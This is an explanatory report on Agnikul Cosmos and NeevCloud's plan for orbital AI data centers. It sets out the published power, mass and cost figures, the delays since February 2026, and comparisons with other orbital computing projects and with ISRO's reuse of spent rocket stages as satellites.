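# Agnikul and NeevCloud's plan for hundreds of orbital AI data centers

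## What the two companies announced and what has happened since

On 12 February 2026 two Indian companies, the rocket builder Agnikul Cosmos and the cloud-computing provider NeevCloud, announced a plan to put an AI data center into orbit. A trial unit was to fly before the end of the year. If it worked, more than 600 others would follow over the next three years. Each would sit on the last stage of an Agnikul rocket, which would stay in space and serve as a satellite instead of becoming scrap. By mid-November 2026 none had flown. Agnikul had just signed a deal for a plant to make the units, but its chief executive, Srinath Ravichandran, did not expect the company's next launch until the first half of 2027, according to Business Standard's *Agnikul to set up Andhra Pradesh facility for orbital data centre units* (2026).

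Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Agnikul and NeevCloud want to use the lowest part of it, between 350 and 500 km, where a satellite circles the Earth about 16 times a day. At that height, a satellite passes over any one place within minutes and then drops below the horizon. Serving users without a break therefore requires a constellation, a group of satellites that work together so that at least one is always within reach.

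A rocket reaches orbit in stages, each with its own engines and propellant. The first stage lifts the vehicle off the ground and falls away once its tanks are empty. The upper stage, which fires last, carries the payload up to orbital speed and releases it. The upper stage is then in orbit too, and launch companies normally discard it. Agnikul wants to fit it with solar panels and keep it running as a satellite bus, the part of a satellite that provides the payload with power, pointing, cooling and communications.

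The payload is a set of AI chips, which are processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that do many simple calculations at once. They range from camera parts that draw a few watts to data-center processors that draw about a kilowatt. Developers need thousands of the large ones, for weeks or months, to train an advanced AI model. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request, takes far less computing. In a March interview with the news agency PTI, published by NewsDrum as *How Agnikul's AI data centre in space would work*, Ravichandran said the orbital units would do inference for that reason.

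### The companies and their agreement

Agnikul, founded in 2017, grew out of a combustion research center at IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai. It builds Agnibaan, a small rocket with 3D-printed engines. In a July 2026 summary of its business, Agnikul said it sells launches by the kilogram to small-satellite operators and did not mention data centers. The company's only flight so far, in May 2024, was a two-minute test that reached a height of about 8 km, The Express Tribune reported. The rocket never came near orbit, so the flight cannot have proved that upper stages can be converted into data centers, although the space analyst Girish Linganna said in The Week's *NeevCloud partners with Agnikul Cosmos* (2026) that it had.

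NeevCloud rents out computing power for AI. It belongs to RackBank Datacenters, an Indian data center company, and Narendra Sen founded both, according to ICAI's *Narendra Sen Profile* (2025), a page from India's institute of chartered accountants. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Neev Cloud*, an entry in their ratings of GPU rental companies, write that NeevCloud planned to install 40,000 GPUs at Indore, in central India, by 2026, and placed a first order for 8,000 in mid-2024. They add that the company did not want them to test its service and that its website offered the newest chips for "pre-reservation". The GPUs may exist, but these specialist reviewers could not confirm that NeevCloud runs a large AI cluster even on the ground, where technicians can repair the hardware.

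Under the plan, Agnikul supplies the rocket and the converted upper stage. NeevCloud supplies the computing hardware, operates it in orbit and manages the work through its cloud software. NeevCloud's reasons mostly concern speed. In the statement behind W.Media's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to launch India’s first indigenous AI data center* (2026), it said that more than 80 percent of the world's people live more than 200 milliseconds from the nearest AI data center, too far for drones, remote surgery or factory control. Agnikul's statement, which PTI carried in Rediff's *Agnikul & NeevCloud*, put more weight on Indian control over defense and financial computing, and on cost, because customers would not have to design their own satellites. Both companies also cited a $255 billion world market for AI inference. Nearly all of that market is on the ground. In Computer Weekly's *India aims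 for the stars with orbital datacentres*, Sen valued the orbital sector at $3 billion to $5 billion over the next two to three years.

Agnikul called the deal its "first commercial agreement" to launch an orbital data center module, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Looks to Orbit for Its Next Data Centre* also calls it a commercial agreement. NeevCloud instead announced a memorandum of understanding. NeevCloud's description is better supported, because Agnikul's Ravichandran later used it himself. In *Data centres in space will be a reality soon, says Agnikul's Srinath*, an interview with Arun Prasath, he said that Agnikul had signed a memorandum with a data center company and that the project would be among the first of its kind "if fruitful".

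Under Indian contract law, a document is binding, whatever its title, if the parties intended legal obligations and the terms are definite enough to enforce. Memoranda of understanding usually don't meet that test for the main deal. The parties state what they hope to do, bind themselves at most to confidentiality or exclusive talks, and leave price, delivery and liability to a later contract. No published account of this memorandum mentions a launch price, a deposit or a penalty for a missed date. Unless the companies have signed a further, undisclosed contract, either could probably walk away at little cost, and the dates and quantities in the announcement are best read as intentions.

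### The published figures

Most of the numbers for the satellite come from two articles, Vishwakarma's *Agnikul Cosmos and NeevCloud plans to launch AI data-centre platform* and CRN Asia's *NeevCloud and Agnikul Cosmos to build India’s first AI data centre*. They match so closely that both probably draw on the same company briefing, so the second only weakly confirms the first. NDTV's *Uninterrupted Solar Power, Free Cooling* adds figures from interviews with an Agnikul engineer and with Sen. Computer Weekly is the only source for the power supply.

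| Item | Published figure | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Payload capacity | Up to 500 kg | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| Hosting platform, within the 500 kg | About 100 kg | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| First NeevCloud satellite | 300–350 kg | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| | About 250 kg | NDTV, 2026 |
| Altitude | 350–500 km | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| AI chips | About 500 | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
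| Power | 10–15 kW at first; later 50 kW, 200 kW or more | Computer Weekly, by April 2026 |
| Workload of one satellite | Up to 100,000 concurrent users, or about 10 million calls a day | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| Cost of the first satellite | About $1 million (₹8–10 crore; a crore is ten million) | Vishwakarma, 2026 |
| Time in orbit | One to three months for the first; three to five years for later ones | NDTV, 2026 |
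| Fleet by 2027 | 30–40 satellites | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |
| Full fleet | More than 600 "over the next three years" | Rediff, 12 February 2026; W.Media, 13 February 2026 |
| | More than 600 by 2030 | Vishwakarma and CRN Asia, 2026 |

The reported masses are hard to reconcile. A 100 kg platform and a 300–350 kg satellite leave 50 to 100 kg of the 500 kg, which Vishwakarma assigns to more data center modules. NDTV's figure of 250 kg would fit if the 350 kg already included the 100 kg platform, but Vishwakarma counts the two separately. The bigger problem is that 500 kg exceeds the rocket's published capacity. The Express Tribune gave Agnibaan's design capacity in 2024 as up to 300 kg, to an altitude of about 700 km. A rocket can carry more to a lower orbit, which narrows the gap, but in its launch schedule as of late April 2026, Agnikul offered no more than 300 kg to low Earth orbit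 on either of its next two flights. The 500 kg must refer to a more powerful version of the rocket or to a way of counting that neither company has explained.

The power and price seem low for 500 chips. If all of the 10–15 kW reached the chips, each would get 20 to 30 watts. If the whole $1 million went on chips, with nothing left for solar panels, radiators or structure, each could cost $2,000. Those figures fit small, low-power processors and are far below those of the large data-center GPUs that NeevCloud advertises on the ground. Computer Weekly gives the 10–15 kW for "initial deployments" and does not specify that it means one satellite, so this estimate could be wrong, but a higher figure for a single satellite would be hard to reconcile with its weight. Neither company has publicly named the chip.

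The workload figures are less informative than they seem. Ten million calls a day is about 116 a second for the whole satellite, or one every four seconds for each of its 500 chips. Spread over 100,000 users, it is 100 calls each per day, or one every 14 minutes, so "concurrent" must mean something like signed in, not waiting for an answer at the same moment. The articles also don't specify which model would handle the calls. Sorting one small image into a category takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to generate a page of text with a large language model, so a promise of 10 million image calls a day would be much easier to keep.

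Vishwakarma reports that the companies will pay for the first satellite from their own funds, but gives no separate figure for the launch. Sen told NDTV that the hardware alone would cost several crore rupees, most of it for the AI chips, which is compatible with ₹8–10 crore.

The two versions of the long-term target nearly agree. The three years start after a successful trial, so if the trial takes place at the end of 2026, the six-hundredth satellite would come at about the end of 2029. To reach 30 to 40 satellites by 2027, Agnikul would have to go from no orbital flights to some 30 or 40 within about a year of the trial, because each data center occupies its own upper stage and so needs its own launch. Both articles present the 2027 figure as an aim that depends on the first results.

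### From the February announcement to the November deal

The end-of-2026 date was ambitious from the start. After the 2024 test, Agnikul hoped to fly an orbital mission towards the end of the 2025 financial year, according to Eastern Eye's *Indian startup launches privately built rocket*. It missed that target. In December 2025, seven weeks before the announcement with NeevCloud, Ravichandran thought a first commercial launch in 2026 was very likely but had no set date, Das (2025) reported in *Agnikul foresees 100 launches a year for its reusable rocket*.

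The two companies showed a model of the converted stage at the AI Impact Expo in New Delhi, with solar panels on either side and a black structure on top for the computers. S. Nani, an avionics engineer at Agnikul, told NDTV that for its first orbital mission the company planned to fly exactly what visitors could see and keep it working for one to three months. Sen said "someone has to bet" when asked about NeevCloud's proposal to put its hardware on a rocket that had never reached orbit.

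In interviews over the next two months, the companies kept to the date but described the first flight more modestly. Padmanabhan (2026), in *India wants AI sovereignty. Agnikul says that means going to space*, an article based on an interview with Agnikul's chief operating officer, Moin SPM, reported that the two companies aimed to have more than 600 units in orbit within three years if the first missions succeeded. A day later, on 3 March, PTI published its interview with Ravichandran, who still expected to launch the prototype by the end of the year. He said it was meant to show that Agnikul could build such a thing, not to earn money, and that commercial work would begin in 2027. Moin SPM told Computer Weekly that the pilot would test the architecture, power systems and data handling before the companies built more. Ravichandran told Prasath only that a prototype would fly "soon".

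In late April, Agnikul's launch schedule still listed a flight carrying up to 100 kg for the first quarter of 2026, which had already ended. It also listed one carrying up to 300 kg for the second quarter, but neither flight took place.

In July, S. Somanath, a former chairman of the Indian space agency ISRO, joined Agnikul's board as an observer, and the company used the occasion to describe its next flight, Mission 02. The first stage would come down in the ocean for recovery. The upper stage would place a payload in orbit and then become a working platform, according to Entrepreneur India's *Former ISRO Chief Somanath Joins AgniKul* (2026). Business Today's *Former ISRO chairman S Somanath joins Agnikul board* (2026) likewise described the upper stage's second task as a test of whether it could keep operating after releasing a satellite. Neither Entrepreneur India's account nor The Statesman's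 *Can Agnikul make space history?*, which covers the same mission, mentions NeevCloud, although the data center had been the main news in February.

Agnikul spent the autumn working on its rocket. In September it opened two units in Chennai, one to test complete stages and inspect recovered ones, and the other to make high-pressure tanks. Ravichandran called the first an important capability "as we work towards Mission-02" (Business Standard, *Agnikul Cosmos opens two units, scales infra for reusable rockets*, 2026). Later that month the Indian government agreed to support the company's reusable rocket with ₹200 crore (IANS, *Govt signs pact with Agnikul Cosmos for Rs 200 crore support*, 2026).

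The data center plan returned to the news on 13 November, about a month after Google's prototype went online in orbit. Agnikul signed a deal with the Andhra Pradesh state government to build a plant for orbital data center units in Tirupati district, which also contains the Sriharikota launch site. The initial investment is ₹510 crore, about 50 to 60 times the estimated cost of the first satellite. Business Standard did not report when the plant would open, how much it would produce or where the money would come from.

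Ravichandran's remarks about the plant suggest that Agnikul now has more than one customer in mind. He wants semiconductor companies to build stacks of GPUs and bring them to Tirupati, where Agnikul would fit them to its upper stages. He said that nobody yet leads in GPUs for space and that several large chipmakers are working on them. NeevCloud appears in the article as the first customer, on the February terms. Ravichandran, who heads Agnikul, was still inviting manufacturers to develop suitable chips nine months after the two companies advertised 500 high-performance chips per satellite.

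Ravichandran's launch date, the first half of 2027, rules out a pilot in 2026. He did not mention the earlier deadline in the remarks Business Standard quoted. NeevCloud cannot save time by moving its module to another company's rocket, because the module depends on an Agnikul upper stage for power and support. The delay also leaves less time for the next stage of the plan. If the launch took place in June 2027 and the trial ran for three months, the companies would have about one quarter to put up their 30 to 40 satellites before the end of that year. The three years for the 600 would run to the second half of 2030.

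Ravichandran said that the next launch would show the reusable rocket and the company's "unique upper-stage technologies", but he did not say in those remarks whether it would reach orbit. It probably will if all goes well, because Agnikul's next planned flight is Mission 02, which the company described in July as an orbital mission.

NeevCloud's hardware is much less certain to be on board. The engineer at the Expo said it would be on the first orbital flight, but Agnikul can test a converted upper stage with no data center attached, and the July accounts of Mission 02 are equally consistent with such a test. The first flight on Agnikul's spring schedule had capacity for up to 100 kg. If that is the flight now due in 2027, the 250 kg module that NDTV described is too heavy for it, and NeevCloud would have to send something much smaller or wait for a later rocket.

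## What counts as a data center in orbit

Space companies use the term "data center" for machines ranging from a 15 kg camera satellite that draws 120 watts to a planned rocket stage that would generate a megawatt. The most useful definition of an orbital data center is based on purpose: a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main product is computing for customers.

Onboard processing is computing that a satellite does on data from its own sensors. For example, a satellite that watches for wildfires might send down only the pictures that contain smoke. Its operator sells pictures or alerts, and the computer makes them cheaper to deliver. The software can be quite advanced. The satellite operator Loft Orbital and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory have run a model in space that interprets images as well as text, according to the company's announcement, *NASA Puts Google’s Gemma Large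 Language Model in Orbit* (2026).

A ground data center that uses satellite links does not count as a data center in orbit. When a ship's crew sends a question to a chatbot over satellite internet, the satellites only relay the signal, and the AI runs in a building on Earth.

These differences matter because the case for computing in orbit is strongest when the data is already there. Some imaging satellites produce nearly 50 terabytes a day, according to O'Callaghan's *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space* (2026). A 2.5-gigabit-per-second laser link would need about 44 hours to send that much, so the satellite would fall further behind every day. If it analyzes the images itself, it can send a short result instead. However, if the software misses something, the customer may need a new image, according to Makhana Mornings' *Google’s orbital AI test and India’s onboard-computing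 experiment* (2026). Computing in orbit doesn't reduce transmission in this way for a question typed in Chennai, because the question starts on the ground and the answer has to return there.

Six questions help to place a particular satellite:

- Whose data does it process? An operator that analyzes only its own pictures is doing onboard processing, however large the computer.
- Where does the data come from: the satellite's own sensors, other spacecraft or the ground?
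- Who buys the computing, if anyone does?
- How much power is there? Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so this figure also sets how much cooling the satellite needs.
- How long can the computer run at full load?
- Can several satellites share a job that is too big for one?

A satellite's data and customers determine whether it counts as an orbital data center, while its power, running time and links determine how useful it would be as one.

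### What has flown

Starcloud-1, built by an American startup, reached orbit in November 2025. It was the size of a small fridge and carried one Nvidia GPU of the kind used in data centers on the ground. Before the launch, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expected it to have 100 times the processing power of any other computer in space, but The Information called it "almost comically under-powered" beside existing data centers. In December, Starcloud said the chip had run a version of Google's Gemma language model and trained a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. A data-center GPU had therefore survived a launch and worked in orbit for some weeks, though neither job required it to run at full power for days or was done for a paying customer.

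Google's Project Suncatcher is a research program on networks of solar-powered satellites that would carry the company's AI chips, called TPUs. The first prototype launched on 1 October 2026 with four TPUs. It generates up to 1 kW, so it can run only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). After about three weeks of checks, Google's engineers sent up a prompt during a pass over a ground station. The Gemma 4 model on board wrote a haiku about being in space, and the satellite sent it back while flying over Svalbard, in Arctic Norway.

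Travis Beals, a senior director at Google, announced the result as the first AI response from a "data center class TPU in orbit" (Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The claim covers only TPUs, so it is compatible with Starcloud's earlier results, which came from a GPU.

The flight has so far shown little about sustained load. Twenty minutes is about a fifth of an orbit, and the model ran on stored solar energy, so the solar panels did not have to supply power as fast as the chip used it. A short run also makes heat easier to manage. If the chip drew the full 1 kW for 20 minutes, it would release 1.2 megajoules, enough to warm 100 kg of aluminum by about 13 °C. A satellite's structure could absorb that heat and radiate it away before the next run. A commercial data center would have to shed heat as fast as its chips produced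 it, for months.

Google's engineers will next measure how its TPUs perform in the temperatures and radiation of orbit, and whether they can sustain computing work there, according to EconoTimes' *Google’s Satellite Returns Its First AI-Generated Haiku From Orbit* (2026). The company had already tested the chips in a proton beam on the ground, and Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* described the results as promising.

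A single satellite also cannot test how satellites share work. In its original announcement of *Project Suncatcher*, Google promised two prototypes by early 2027, and its satellite partner, Planet, said they would fly in tandem and exchange data over fast links. Google now plans a linked pair for 2027, with more power than the first satellite, if the chips hold up. Suncatcher has no customers yet, so the prototype is a test of parts for an orbital data center.

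TakeMe2Space, a startup in Hyderabad, is closer to selling a service. Its customers upload an AI model through a website and choose a place on the map. When the satellite passes over, it takes a picture, runs the model and sends down the result, such as a crop health score for each of 1,000 farms. Its founder, Ronak Kumar Samantray, told Agarwal in *Our goal is to build data centres in space* that the company charges $2 a minute, or about $200 for a full orbit. Customers pay for computing, as they would at a data center, but the data comes from the satellite's own camera, so the service is also onboard processing. The company also offers storage at $400 per terabyte per month, mainly to banks and defense users who want a backup copy in orbit. Those customers would send their data up from Earth.

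The company's record in orbit is short. Its demonstrator, MOI-TD, launched on 30 December 2024, attached to the upper stage of a rocket from India's space agency, ISRO, which keeps the used stage running as a platform called POEM. Makhana Mornings reports that MOI-TD received uploaded models, ran code and returned results, although its camera had a problem. Free Press Journal's *Hyderabad Startup TakeMe2Space To Launch India's First Orbital Data Centre Mission* reports more than 20 experiments. A launch failure in January 2026 destroyed the company's next satellite, MOI-1.

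Another satellite, TakeMe2Space's MOI-1A, launched on the same day as Google's prototype. The company's register of missions lists it as lost in orbit, according to Makhana Mornings, a small site that found no cause. No other outlet has reported the loss, but it is probably real, since a company has little reason to record a loss that didn't happen. The register gave November as a tentative date for the next attempt, MOI-1B.

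Even in working order, a satellite of this type could not have run its computer at full power for long. TakeMe2Space's published specification for MOI-1 allots 120 watts to the payload, but lists solar panels that peak at 67.2 watts and a 200 watt-hour battery. In a typical low orbit, with about an hour of sunlight followed by 35 minutes of darkness, a 120-watt load would drain the full battery in less than three hours. Over many orbits, the panels could support that load about a third of the time, before counting the satellite's other equipment. On the same page, the company advertises "continuous operation through eclipse", the part of each orbit spent in the Earth's shadow. The battery could run the payload at full power through one eclipse, but continuous operation would require a much lighter load. Samantray also described larger, motorized panels, so a later version may be able to run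 at full power for longer.

Axiom Space, an American company developing a space station, intends its orbital computers mainly to serve other spacecraft. Axiom Space (2025) announced two computing "nodes" for Kepler Communications' network of relay satellites. The nodes launched with the first of those satellites in January 2026. Other satellites can send them data over 2.5-gigabit laser links. In one proposed use, a node would combine readings from several military and commercial satellites to track a threat, without waiting for a ground station. The nodes count as an orbital data center by purpose, because they process customers' data from customers' own sensors. They grew out of small computers that Axiom had tested on the International Space Station since 2022. The announcement gives no power or running time for the nodes and describes growth from kilowatts to megawatts as a later goal.

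### What companies plan to fly next

TakeMe2Space wants to launch two 100 kg satellites on a SpaceX rocket in late 2028. Each would have about 1.5 kW of power, 10 Nvidia Thor GPUs and a camera, and a laser link would let the pair divide up work. Samantray, who sells such a service, called this combination "the smallest unit of an orbital data centre that actually behaves like one", according to Free Press Journal. That is a useful minimum, and no Indian satellite has met it. The mission would also be the first Indian test of sharing computing work between spacecraft.

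SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for orbital computing. The first, Starmind AI1, would carry a computer derived from Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which on the ground links 72 GPUs and 36 other processors in a single rack so that they work as one machine. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has said the satellite will launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with a "significant scale-up" in 2028, according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026). Nvidia's previous 72-GPU rack draws about 120 kW. If SpaceX flies a full set of chips and runs them all at once, the satellite will need more than 100 times the power of Google's prototype and be a far harder test of cooling than anything flown so far.

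The design most like Agnikul's comes from Cowboy Space, an American startup that wants to build a rocket whose upper stage turns into a 1-megawatt data center in orbit (Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Rebrands as Cowboy Space, Expanding Plans to In-Orbit Compute and Launch*, 2026). Each stage could weigh 20 to 25 tonnes and carry nearly 800 GPUs, and the company does not expect to launch the rocket before late 2028 (Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers*). Cowboy's first satellite launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026 (Boyle, *SpaceX’s rideshare launch kicks off milestone mission for Starfish Space’s first Otter*, 2026). The company said in May that this satellite would try to beam power to Earth, so its flight does not test the rocket stage.

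### Where the Indian plan fits

NeevCloud's satellite would be an orbital data center by purpose, since the company wants to sell inference to outside customers. Its references to users and calls imply that many requests would come from the ground. The planned uses also include analyzing satellite images, which resembles onboard processing. The announcement, as published by The Tech Panda, describes a "continuous, near real-time" network for users in defense and shipping, among others. These customers may want both kinds of service, such as a search for vessels in new images and an answer to a question sent from a ship.

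The plan is harder to judge because it mixes two uses: analyzing images in orbit and answering AI requests from the ground. TakeMe2Space's demonstrator is some evidence that image analysis in orbit is feasible and that customers will try it, but much weaker evidence that people on the ground will send ordinary AI requests to space. To analyze images, NeevCloud would also need a camera on its own satellite or a fast link to someone else's imaging satellite.

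Epoch AI's *Google Mesa* (2026) estimates that one Google site in Arizona has 183 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to about 290,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The table gives the size of the satellites in the same units.

| System | Power | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TakeMe2Space's MOI-1 design | 120 W for the payload | One lost at launch; a successor reported lost in orbit | TakeMe2Space; Free Press Journal; Makhana Mornings |
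| Google's Suncatcher prototype | Up to 1 kW | In orbit | Stanciuc |
| TakeMe2Space's linked pair | 1.5 kW each | Planned for late 2028 | Free Press Journal |
| NeevCloud's first satellite | 10–15 kW | Not expected before 2027 | Computer Weekly |
| Cowboy Space's rocket stage | About 1 MW | Not expected before late 2028 | Data Center Frontier |
| 600 satellites like NeevCloud's first | 6–9 MW | Planned | Calculated |
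| Google's Mesa site, on the ground | 183 MW | Operating | Epoch AI |

A supply of 10–15 kW would be much larger than the Suncatcher prototype's. On the ground, it would run one ordinary rack of servers, or about a tenth of one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. NeevCloud would need between 12,000 and 18,000 such satellites to match the power of the Mesa site. The full fleet of 600 would have 3 to 5 percent of the site's power, or about two-thirds if the later satellites reach the 200 kW the companies have mentioned.

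The first satellite would also have to produce two to four times as much power per kilogram as TakeMe2Space expects from its 2028 pair, if the published masses of 250 to 350 kg are right.

The companies have promised only that the first unit will stay in orbit for one to three months. They have not said how many hours a day its chips would run. If NeevCloud ran 10 kW of chips around the clock for even one month, that would be something neither Starcloud nor Google has reported. A few short sessions a day would add much less to what is already known. A single satellite also has no other satellites to share work with, so the "continuous" network will not be possible until the fleet is in orbit.

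### The claims to be first

Sources differ on how they describe the plan as "India's first". W.Media called it the first "indigenous" AI-powered data center in space. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that the companies describe it as the country's first attempt at a space-based AI data center, while Vishwakarma reported that they call it the first "privately led" platform of its kind.

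TakeMe2Space has a good claim to have been earlier on the last two counts. It is a private Indian company, and its demonstrator ran uploaded AI models in orbit more than a year before NeevCloud and Agnikul's first announcement. When TakeMe2Space signed an agreement with an Australian chip supplier at a space congress in Sydney in 2025, the South Australian Space Industry Centre's *AICRAFT tech set to power mega satellite constellation* was already calling its plan "India’s first space-based data centre". A Free Press Journal headline about the 2028 mission made a similar claim, but the article limited it to the first *networked* one.

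NeevCloud's "indigenous" label is easier to defend against the 2028 pair, which will launch on an American rocket, but it does not distinguish the plan from MOI-TD, which flew on an Indian one. NeevCloud could still meet a stricter standard by flying the first Indian satellite whose main job is to answer requests from the ground, with kilowatts of power to do it, if its hardware flies in 2027 and works.

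Agnikul was not the first to share hardware between rocket and satellite. ISRO had already made satellites out of rocket stages with POEM, and MOI-TD ran its AI models on one of them. Agnikul describes its converted upper stage as patented, in the statement that Rediff carried, and told businessline (2026) that hosting a data center was "a natural extension of our rocket". A patent covers a particular way of doing something, so it does not show that nobody had turned a rocket stage into a satellite before.

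Agnikul has a better case if the claim covers only commercial data centers that draw kilowatts. It announced its plan in February 2026, and Cowboy Space followed in May. Agnikul would attach a module that NeevCloud supplies, while Cowboy intends to integrate the rocket and data center more closely. "The rocket and the data center are a single design from day one," said its founder, Baiju Bhatt. Neither company has flown a stage of this kind, so for now Agnikul is ahead only because it announced its plan first.

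## Turning a rocket's upper stage into a satellite

An upper stage reaches orbit with some of what a satellite needs, including a stiff frame, tanks, batteries, a radio, the computer that steered it into orbit and often small thrusters for turning. These parts normally have to work for a few hours at most, and nothing on board recharges the batteries. To keep a stage running for months, Agnikul must add solar panels, rechargeable batteries, sensors that find the Sun and the Earth, a faster radio and surfaces that shed the chips' heat.

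Agnikul has published little about how much of this its own stage already has. On its website, the company describes a second stage with electric pumps feeding its engine. It mentions thrusters and their nitrogen and helium bottles only for the smaller vehicle that flew in 2024, though the orbital stage probably has something similar. The pumps need a powerful battery, which could later store solar energy if it is rechargeable and survives being drained during launch.

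ISRO has done this kind of conversion before. Between June 2022 and December 2024, it flew its PSLV Orbital Experimental Module (POEM) four times, always on the fourth stage of a PSLV rocket.

### From engine cutoff to computing

According to ISRO's brochure for the fourth mission, *PSLV-C60 SPADEX Mission*, the stage's engine was to shut down 13 minutes after liftoff, at a height of 476 km, and the stage would release two satellites about two minutes later. It would then fire its engine twice more, for 31 seconds and 7 seconds, to come down to a circular orbit at 350 km. Agnikul could skip those extra burns if its rocket went straight to the data center's working orbit.

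The next step is passivation, or making the stage safe. Leftover propellant or gas under pressure can burst a tank months later and scatter fragments across many orbits. ISRO's stage releases its remaining oxidizer through the engine, then its fuel, and vents the pressure in the tanks. The escaping fluid pushes the stage around, so ISRO introduced a controlled way of releasing it for POEM-3, according to its *PSLV accomplishes zero orbital debris mission* (2024).

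Agnikul has less time for this step. The PSLV's fourth stage burns propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, but Agnibaan uses liquid oxygen, which boils at −183 °C. Sunlight will warm the tank and raise the pressure until the stage vents the oxygen, so Agnikul can't keep leftover oxygen for months to restart the main engine at the end of the mission.

After passivation, ISRO hands control of the stage to a separate set of POEM electronics. A flexible solar panel and a lithium-ion battery supply power. Agnikul's larger panels, which were on either side of the stage in the New Delhi model, would presumably have to fold inside the rocket's nose cone and swing out in orbit. If one jammed, the satellite could lose half its power.

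The stage must also stop tumbling and turn its panels to the Sun. POEM can point to within about one degree in sunlight and five in the Earth's shadow. That is accurate enough for solar panels, which lose less than 1 percent of their power at an error of five degrees. A laser link to another satellite must be pointed hundreds of times more precisely. POEM's radio sends at most 1 megabit per second, so a satellite serving thousands of users would need a much faster one.

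The operators can switch on the computers only after this, a few at a time, while watching the temperatures. Google spent about three weeks on checks before its prototype answered a prompt. If Agnikul and NeevCloud took as long, a one-month mission would leave them little more than a week of computing.

### How far POEM supports the plan

ISRO has shown that a used rocket stage can work as a satellite. Its first three POEM missions carried 21 experiments in total, according to ISRO's *POEM-3 Mission achieves all its Payload objectives* (2024), and the fourth carried 24, including TakeMe2Space's AI demonstrator. ISRO offers experimenters up to three months in orbit, according to its *POEM-4 in PSLV-C60 / SpaDeX Mission* (2024). Agnikul's target for its first flight has the same upper limit.

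The 10–15 kW planned for NeevCloud is 20 to 100 times the power that POEM has offered experiments, which was roughly 150 to 500 watts depending on the mission. POEM-4's 50 amp-hour battery holds about 1.4 kilowatt-hours at the platform's usual 28 volts. That would run a 10 kW load for about eight minutes, while a pass through the Earth's shadow lasts about 35 minutes.

Agnikul can't close this gap by copying ISRO's earlier design, which wrapped solar cells around the tank. The Sun lights only one side of a cylinder at a time, so a tank 1.3 m wide and 3 m long would catch about 4 m² of sunlight, enough for little more than 1 kW. Agnikul therefore needs the wings shown on its model. ISRO's POEM-2 flew in 2023 with solar panels that unfold in orbit, but that platform offers only hundreds of watts.

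POEM's electronics are also a poor model for a satellite that has to work for years. ISRO used industrial-grade parts in a "single-chain" arrangement, so no backup takes over when a part fails. That is sensible for a cheap platform that needs to last three months, and the experiments on POEM-3 met their goals within one month. A commercial satellite that has to run for three to five years would need either backups or much tougher parts, and both add cost.

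TakeMe2Space, the only Indian company that has run customers' AI models on a converted stage, has chosen separate satellites for its next step. Business Standard's *TakeMe2Space to fly India's first orbital data centre on Falcon 9* (2026) reports that the company wants six in all, starting with the pair due in 2028. ISRO doesn't offer a POEM with kilowatts of power or a life of several years, so TakeMe2Space's choice is only weak evidence against Agnikul's design.

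ISRO had already kept upper stages working in orbit on its POEM flights, so The Statesman was wrong to describe Mission 02's working upper stage as a first for India. Agnikul's Moin SPM made a more careful claim in a statement carried by ChinaTechNews.com's *Into the Blue* (2026), saying that the conversion takes the company into "territory that few teams globally have operated in". Somanath, Agnikul's board observer, led ISRO during all four POEM flights, so the company now has access to some of that experience.

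### What Agnikul patented

Agnikul's US patent, *Combined launch vehicle and satellite system*, describes a design in which "the satellite itself is an upper stage". It covers a way of dropping empty tanks, but not a way of keeping the stage working in orbit. Khadri and Ravichandran applied for the patent in 2021, and the US patent office granted it on 11 November 2025.

The stage has two sets of propellant tanks, one above the other. The engine empties the lower set first. Valves close the pipes, a clamp or a pneumatic device releases the empty tanks, and the stage coasts briefly while it switches to the upper set. The stage later drops those tanks too, and the satellite is then ready to enter its final orbit.

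Dropping tanks helps because a rocket's gain in speed depends on the ratio of its mass before and after it burns its propellant:

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ the starting mass and m₁ the final mass. A hypothetical stage has 400 kg of satellite and engine, two 50 kg sets of tanks and 1,000 kg of propellant in each set. With an exhaust speed of 3.3 km/s, it gains 5.31 km/s if it keeps all its tanks and 5.55 km/s if it drops the first set once it is empty. Agnikul could use the difference to reach a higher orbit or carry a heavier satellite.

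All ten claims concern the tanks, the pipes and the way they separate, with no mention of solar panels, cooling or work after the stage reaches orbit. On 22 November 2025, eleven days after the US grant, Free Press Journal published a company statement about a "recently-granted patent that extends the operational life of upper stages". The timing suggests that Agnikul meant this patent. If so, the company's description goes well beyond the US claims.

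Another patent may fit the description better. In March, Business Today's *Agnikul Cosmos tests Agnite, the world's largest single-piece 3D-printed booster engine* (2026) reported that the company held patents on "convertible upper-stage architecture and orbital platform technologies" in the United States, Europe and India. "Convertible upper-stage" could refer to the tank patent or a separate invention. *AgniKul Cosmos Patents* (2025), by the patent research firm GreyB, lists 51 filings, nine of them granted, in six families.

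Ravichandran told Vishwakarma that a rocket stage and data center working as one system could be a world first, because other companies keep the rocket and the satellite separate. The general idea of sharing hardware is much older. Agnikul's application discusses a 2005 US patent by Lopata and colleagues for a small rocket whose guidance unit stays with the payload and serves as its satellite bus.

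### Is the stage free hardware?

Ravichandran argues that sharing hardware makes the design "more cost-efficient, more compact and more controlled". The upper stage has to reach orbit anyway. If the data center uses the stage's frame, computer and thrusters, NeevCloud doesn't have to buy those parts again, and Agnikul doesn't need a mechanism to push the satellite away.

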